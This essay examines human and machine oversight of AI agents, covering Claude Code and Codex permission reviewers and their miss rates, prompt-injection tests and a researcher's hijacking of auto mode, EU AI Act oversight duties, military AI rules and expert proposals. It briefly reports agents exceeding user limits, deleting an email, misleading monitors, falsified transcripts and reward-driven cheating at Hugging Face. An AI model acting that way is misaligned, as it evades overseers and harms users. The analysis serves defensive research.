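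The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the model reviews the action again, this time with reasoning. In the March tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

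By design, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve something, and text from a planted web page can't reach it directly. This precaution looks sensible, since Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitors that read it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, unattended runs ended at that limit because they had no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

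Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will block actions that break them. But the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was lost in the same way. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

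### Who still approves by hand

Machine review became the default on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on individual and small-team plans. Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, stayed on manual approval unless they switched. But by November, interactive sessions in the latest versions started with machine review on every plan. The main exceptions are organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law, sessions on older models, and customers who have chosen another setting. Automated runs with no mode set also start in manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless someone has approved it in advance.

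Some customers have a person review part of the agent's work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses machine review for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Both engineers reserve their own review for the few actions that are hard to undo, much as the five countries' guidance recommends.

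### Commercial interest

Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The company benefits when its agent works longer without stopping, and it designed or commissioned the tests in its announcement and chose what to publish.

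It answers that outsiders did much of the testing. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the reviewer with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these examples, down from 12%, and the improvement held on attacks the company had never seen. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the reviewer uses.

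Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that machine review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more outside confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Whether the test resembles a hijacking

A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the user's task is easier to catch than most real attacks. In WebTrap, for example, each harmful step looked like part of the task. The testers' 13.6% looks worse because they missed an easy case. The easy case also makes the machine reviewer look better, because it compares each action with what the user requested.

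In reply, Anthropic cites a separate test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models under machine review. The result is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, though, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so the newer ones did not face attacks adapted to them.

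The same test is more informative about OpenAI's product. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's machine reviewer, so the reviewer removed roughly two-thirds of the successes. (OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these numbers.)

Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded against auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He said Anthropic replied that the mode is a best-effort convenience and not a security guarantee.

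### When the reviewer doesn't know the limits

A machine reviewer can also fail when no attacker is involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader permission than it was. A request to clean up a piece of work, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

Independent researchers have tested this weakness with instructions that leave the limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in April that Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of task.

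In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on three products for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). A typical request was to delete old files from a range of projects, without mentioning that only the user's own files could be deleted. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions. None of them blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than legitimate ones, which makes them close to the coin-tossing reviewer in the off-switch game. With these error rates, the payment example gives a small loss for Claude Code and larger ones for the other two.

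Stronger reviewing models didn't fix this. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with them. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it reached the reasoning stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. These refusals also raised its false alarms.

The reviewers mostly lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, misses on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and false alarms fell to 3% or less. When nine models were tested with the same procedure, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and also showing the reviewer the agent's tool results cut them to 2%. This supports letting the reviewer see tool results, but Anthropic hides them to keep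 out planted instructions, and the experiment did not test that risk.

For Claude Code, the published miss rates now look like this:

| What the reviewer faced | Source | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic, March | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic, March | 5.7% |
| Tasks with unclear limits | Ji and colleagues, April | 81% |
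| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, August | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | Anthropic, August | 7% |
| Tasks with unclear limits | Yang and colleagues, November | 54% |
| The same actions, with the limits stated | Yang and colleagues, November | 8% |

The versions and tests differ, and the November figures come from only 24 actions. Even so, the results vary far too much for any single number to represent the reviewer's reliability. An operator who quotes the 11% figure assumes that dangerous actions will look dangerous.

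People also have an advantage when limits are unclear, because the user usually knows whose files are involved, though they may not apply that knowledge by the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and said it was not a "drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes systems. In August it still recommended that people review changes to such systems themselves. Anthropic claims that auto mode reviews actions better than the typical user does, and the evidence for that is fairly good when the danger is obvious.

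### The record from Codex

OpenAI's figures are broadly similar. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own staff, 720 needed approval. Under manual approval, each of these would have interrupted someone. The machine reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

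In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections designed to run outside code or steal data. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers still managed to mislead it. They also warn that it can't be relied on against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

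The sandbox handled 93% of the sampled actions before any human or machine reviewer had to judge them. Clear limits helped the agents in Yang's experiment even more than they helped the reviewers. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Those limits were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key. Ordinary users would have to write their own, and most of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment only told the assistant to ask.

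## Laws, military rules and expert proposals for human oversight

Lawmakers and defence officials require that a person be able to oversee certain AI systems, but they have often put off specifying which decisions that person should make or how many mistakes the person has to catch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, or AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it and is usually the operator.

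Article 14 covers human oversight. Its current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot anomalies. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The system must halt "in a safe state", which is sensible because stopping a machine mid-task can be dangerous.

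These duties address real failures. For example, the programmers who produced evidence of a fault but misread it needed help interpreting it. The duty on automation bias looks weakest, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A provider can add an on-screen warning, but it can't control how much time the deployer gives a reviewer for each case.

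Article 14 lists what overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A system could in principle comply even if its overseers missed half of the bad outputs.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses half of the false matches and their errors are independent, only a quarter get through. In practice their errors will overlap, because both see the same blurry photograph next to the same suggested name. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though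 a false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their freedom.

*Article 15*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned model components and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems to cover a hidden line in a CV that changes the candidate's score. The Act requires measures suited to the circumstances and the risks. This can't mean complete immunity, since nobody knows how to provide it.

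The Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for, and autonomy matters only once a system is on the list. A model that scores CVs is therefore covered although it takes no action of its own, whereas an email assistant that could send its user's resignation generally isn't. (Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.)

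### Later dates and some exemptions

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026.

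Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. A provider that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the duty that standard covers. The standards could add what Article 14 lacks, such as a test of whether overseers notice errors.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a CV-scoring tool to private employers in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may never have to meet Article 14.

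The amendments also moved machinery onto a list of products to which Articles 14 and 15 do not directly apply, and changed the EU's machinery regulation instead. This matters for industrial robots, for which a stop button is most obviously useful. Under the amendments, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This should mainly save companies a second assessment.

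Enforcement became stronger in one way. When the same company makes both a model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise that system. The office can order the company to keep records and explain how the system works, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The US Defense Department issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, before the AI Act, and revised them in January 2023. Scharre, who argued that a person limits the damage a failing weapon can do, led the group that drafted the original directive.

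The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is broad enough that it doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets for two hours.

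It treats hacking as an ordinary cause of failure. The original text lists enemy cyberattack and supply-chain infiltration alongside human error, faulty code, jamming and surprises on the battlefield. It also calls for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could give unauthorised parties control. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses its communications link, it must not start selecting new targets by itself. This rule addresses the danger that a cut link removes human control while the weapon stays active.

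Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. These weapons are exempt because they have to react quickly, but that speed also makes them difficult to supervise.

The 2023 definitions seem to have still been in force in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for an update. The department is also reorganising around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in early October 2026 and that an internal memo has since set deadlines for it.

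### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) includes a longer quotation in which Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This leaves some ambiguity, because the first statement would cover a single drone strike and the second might not.

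In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This wording is broader still and doesn't mention weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

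Joe Biden and Xi reached an earlier, narrower but firmer agreement in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting.

Both governments' public endorsement of human control still has some value, because officials in either country can now cite it. But being "involved" is a weak standard, and the Patriot operator who approved the shot at a British jet in 2003 met it. Neither government could easily check whether the other was complying, because the same drone can wait for approval or act without it, depending on its software.

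### Where experts would put the check

Experts on AI agents have been more specific about when a person should step in. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest survey of their proposals. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as Summer Yue, whose email OpenClaw deleted. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, a companion report on agents recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive or reversible the action is.

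One such point comes before the agent starts, when a person can review its plan. The person sees the whole task and can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Plan review alone does little against prompt injection, because the agent may read a malicious web page after the user has approved the plan. The agent must also be held to the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Some designs enforce the plan, such as CaMeL, which turns the user's command into a restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text from a stranger can't silently become a command. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a guarantee that does not depend on detecting the attack.

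The most common proposal is to require human approval before irreversible actions. Singapore's guidance for agents, which Bengio and colleagues quote, would require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. Limiting prompts this way could considerably reduce approval fatigue. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, so a prompt for those alone would appear about once every 125 actions.

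However, someone has to decide in advance which actions belong on the list. OpenAI, in comments to the US government quoted in the Singapore report, argued that an incident may result from the order and combination of tool calls that are not alarming individually. For example, reading a file and sending an email can each be harmless, but emailing the file can leak private information. Google DeepMind has also warned that attackers can target the person approving actions, by deliberately wearing them down or showing them a harmless-looking summary.

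For failures that build up gradually, a person can monitor the agent and interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues advise that the monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI support this advice. Bengio and colleagues also describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. I think the milder steps are underrated. OpenAI's on-call staff in June had to judge whether an alert justified ending a test. Slowing the agents down for an hour while somebody checked would have been an easier decision, because a mistake would have done so little harm.

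Interrupting an agent does not undo a payment it has already sent, so some proposals also cover reversal. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can undo them together. The Singapore report recommends saving copies of an agent's memory, which would let an operator remove a planted entry by restoring an earlier version.

Revocable credentials limit what an attacker can do with an agent's access. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving an agent each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. Some developers already let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, or run an agent "logged out", without access to the user's accounts. But people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every morning, which need repeated access. The protection that short-lived credentials offer also depends on how narrowly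 they are scoped, as AgentCorruption showed.

The last resort is a shutdown that the agent can't affect. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw says the kill switch must run on a separate system, and China's guidelines call for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. On phones, Huawei forbids agents from disabling the back key or the functions that close a program. With such a switch, Yue would not have had to run to her computer. The report makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for reversing the agent's effects, and that may be a cloud company rather than the user.

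Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the companion report covers agents that outsiders compromise, that people misuse or that malfunction, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goal. The Hugging Face intrusion was at least close to this last case, since training had rewarded the cheating. Revoking an agent's credentials and shutting it down from outside would help in such a case too, because neither requires knowing why the agent is misbehaving.

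### Looking after the overseer

All of these measures except automatic expiry need a person who is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency that the machine can't handle. A programmer who only approves an agent's code may gradually lose the ability to spot its errors.

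The paper adds that the damage may feed back into the agents, because companies train models partly on users' approval. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next review worse. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and does not measure it. Some of the evidence for mental decline is also indirect. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different activity from supervising an agent.

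Many of their remedies are ordinary workplace measures: breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the AI, and no productivity targets that punish careful review. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation so that it doesn't sway them.

Their most useful idea for measurement is the canary, a known error that the deployer plants to see whether the reviewer catches it. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test of Claude Code users served the same purpose. If only two real frauds come before a reviewer in a year, they are too few to estimate the miss rate m. Forty planted ones would give a rough figure and might also keep the reviewer alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring people in this way is workplace surveillance, which an employer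 could misuse in performance reviews. Reviewers might also learn to spot the canaries without getting better at spotting real attacks.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the agent is still working. They also argue that better explanations would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and no screen cures the fatigue of a long shift. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives slightly more reason for optimism about screens, but its sessions were too short to contradict the claim about fatigue.

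### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

Two of the same authors, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, had taken a stricter position a year earlier with Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. Their *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how much control the user gives up, and argues that risks to people rise with each level. Agents at the top level can, roughly, write and run their own code beyond any limits people have set, and the four oppose building them at all. As a warning, they cite a night in 1980 when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked other warning systems, which showed nothing, and called off the alarm.

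In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI much as they control other powerful technologies. They point out that people can control AI without approving each step, and give examples from ordinary engineering and computer security, including limited permissions, audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. They favour public policy that builds resilience by preparing institutions to withstand failures and attacks that nobody can foresee in detail. They worry that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would create single points of failure.

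The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. An agent inside a secure sandbox with a spending cap is not fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense, because people have set limits it can't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably also object to an agent with no enforceable limits, since ordinary security practice rules out such agents.

They would disagree about how much to rely on those limits. A ban gives up useful work for little gain if a company can confine an agent and repair whatever it breaks. But if capable agents keep finding ways out, the limits may fail in practice, and people outside the company suffer the consequences. The intrusion at Hugging Face supports the stricter position. But OpenAI had left out precautions that security professionals consider routine, so its failure also supports applying ordinary security properly. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made this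 criticism to Brangham and Norris of PBS in August 2026, describing the company's monitoring as very weak.

The ban also has a practical problem, because coding agents already write and run their own code. Its effectiveness depends on whether the limits on those agents actually work, which may become clear only after an incident.

### Two criticisms of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares 41 such policies with the evidence on how people use algorithms, and finds that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The requirement still makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, so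 it never has to fix the score or defend using it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

This criticism has good answers. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to a sound system, not in place of one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met its other duties, which include risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The studies of warnings and approval screens also found that supervision can be improved. Finally, removing the requirement would leave the flawed system in place, and it might then run with nobody in a position to correct it.

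These replies don't undermine Green's own proposal. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. Routine approval prompts would probably fail that test, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused, but a review of a few well-explained decisions might pass. The AI Act requires much of the right design for oversight, but it won't require evidence that the overseers are effective unless the coming standards add that.

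In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators, even though automation had limited their control and understanding of the situation.

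In a more recent case, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, so the blame was not entirely misplaced, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The company had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

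One answer to Elish is to give overseers authority and time to match their responsibility. The AI Act partly does this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues' advice on workload would also help. Another answer is to place liability on the company. Marcus wants industry standards that evolve, as in finance, with criminal liability for those who ignore them and cause harm. That would make it harder for a company to blame the person who clicked "approve". But liability rules can backfire if a company can meet the standard by adding approval prompts, which would create more people to blame. A standard that required working limits and measured catch rates would avoid this.

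### One payment agent under each measure

A hypothetical company uses an agent to read invoices from an inbox, match them to orders and make 500 payments a week. A forged email could lead the agent to accept a fake new bank account for a regular supplier. If told to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, the agent could draw on the account reserved for wages. A thief could also steal the key the agent uses to access the bank.

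| Measure | Decision reserved for a person | Forged bank details | Money taken from the wages account | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the plan | Whether the week's list of payments is right | Missed if the email arrives later | Caught if the plan names the account | No effect |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Whether to pay a new or changed account, or any sum above €5,000 | Caught if the person checks with the supplier | Caught if the transfer is on the list | No effect if the thief bypasses the agent's software |
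| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Whether to pause the agent when payments look odd | Often too late for the first payment | Usually reversible in time | Caught only if the monitor sees the bank's own records |
| Revocable credentials | Which accounts the agent may use, and for how long | No effect | Impossible if the agent never had access | Useless to the thief once the key expires |
| Outside shutdown | When to cancel all access at the bank | Stops later payments | Stops later transfers | Stops the thief |

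No single measure handles all three failures well. Approval by a person is the best protection against the forged email, but only if that person has evidence the attacker didn't supply. Reading the invoice and the email more carefully achieves little, because both are forged or compromised, so the person should phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

Approval also works better when it covers fewer payments. Suppose 30 of the 500 payments go to changed accounts or exceed €5,000, and one of those 30 is the only fraudulent payment. With the costs in the earlier payment example, and assuming that a wrongly refused payment is merely delayed, a reviewer who misses half of the bad payments is worth having only if more than 1 payment in 50 is bad. Reviewing only the 30 would meet that threshold, since 1 in 30 is bad, while reviewing all 500 would fall far short. At a minute per payment,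 reviewing the 30 would also take half an hour instead of more than eight hours.

The location of the check matters as much as the number of prompts. An approval step in the agent's software doesn't stop a thief who has the key. But if the bank keeps the list of approved recipients, and only a person with a separate login can change it, a thief with the key can pay only existing suppliers. Choosing who may be paid is therefore the most valuable decision to reserve for a person. It comes up only a few times a week, so there is time to check by phone.

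Some losses would still occur. A dishonest supplier already on the list could send a padded invoice for €4,900, and attackers who learn the threshold will stay under it, as the sellers of the $3 licence may have done. A weekly cap for each supplier would limit the total loss without requiring anyone to monitor the payments.

The company would have to adopt these arrangements voluntarily. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act will not require any of them, even after December 2027, because paying invoices is not among the Act's listed purposes.
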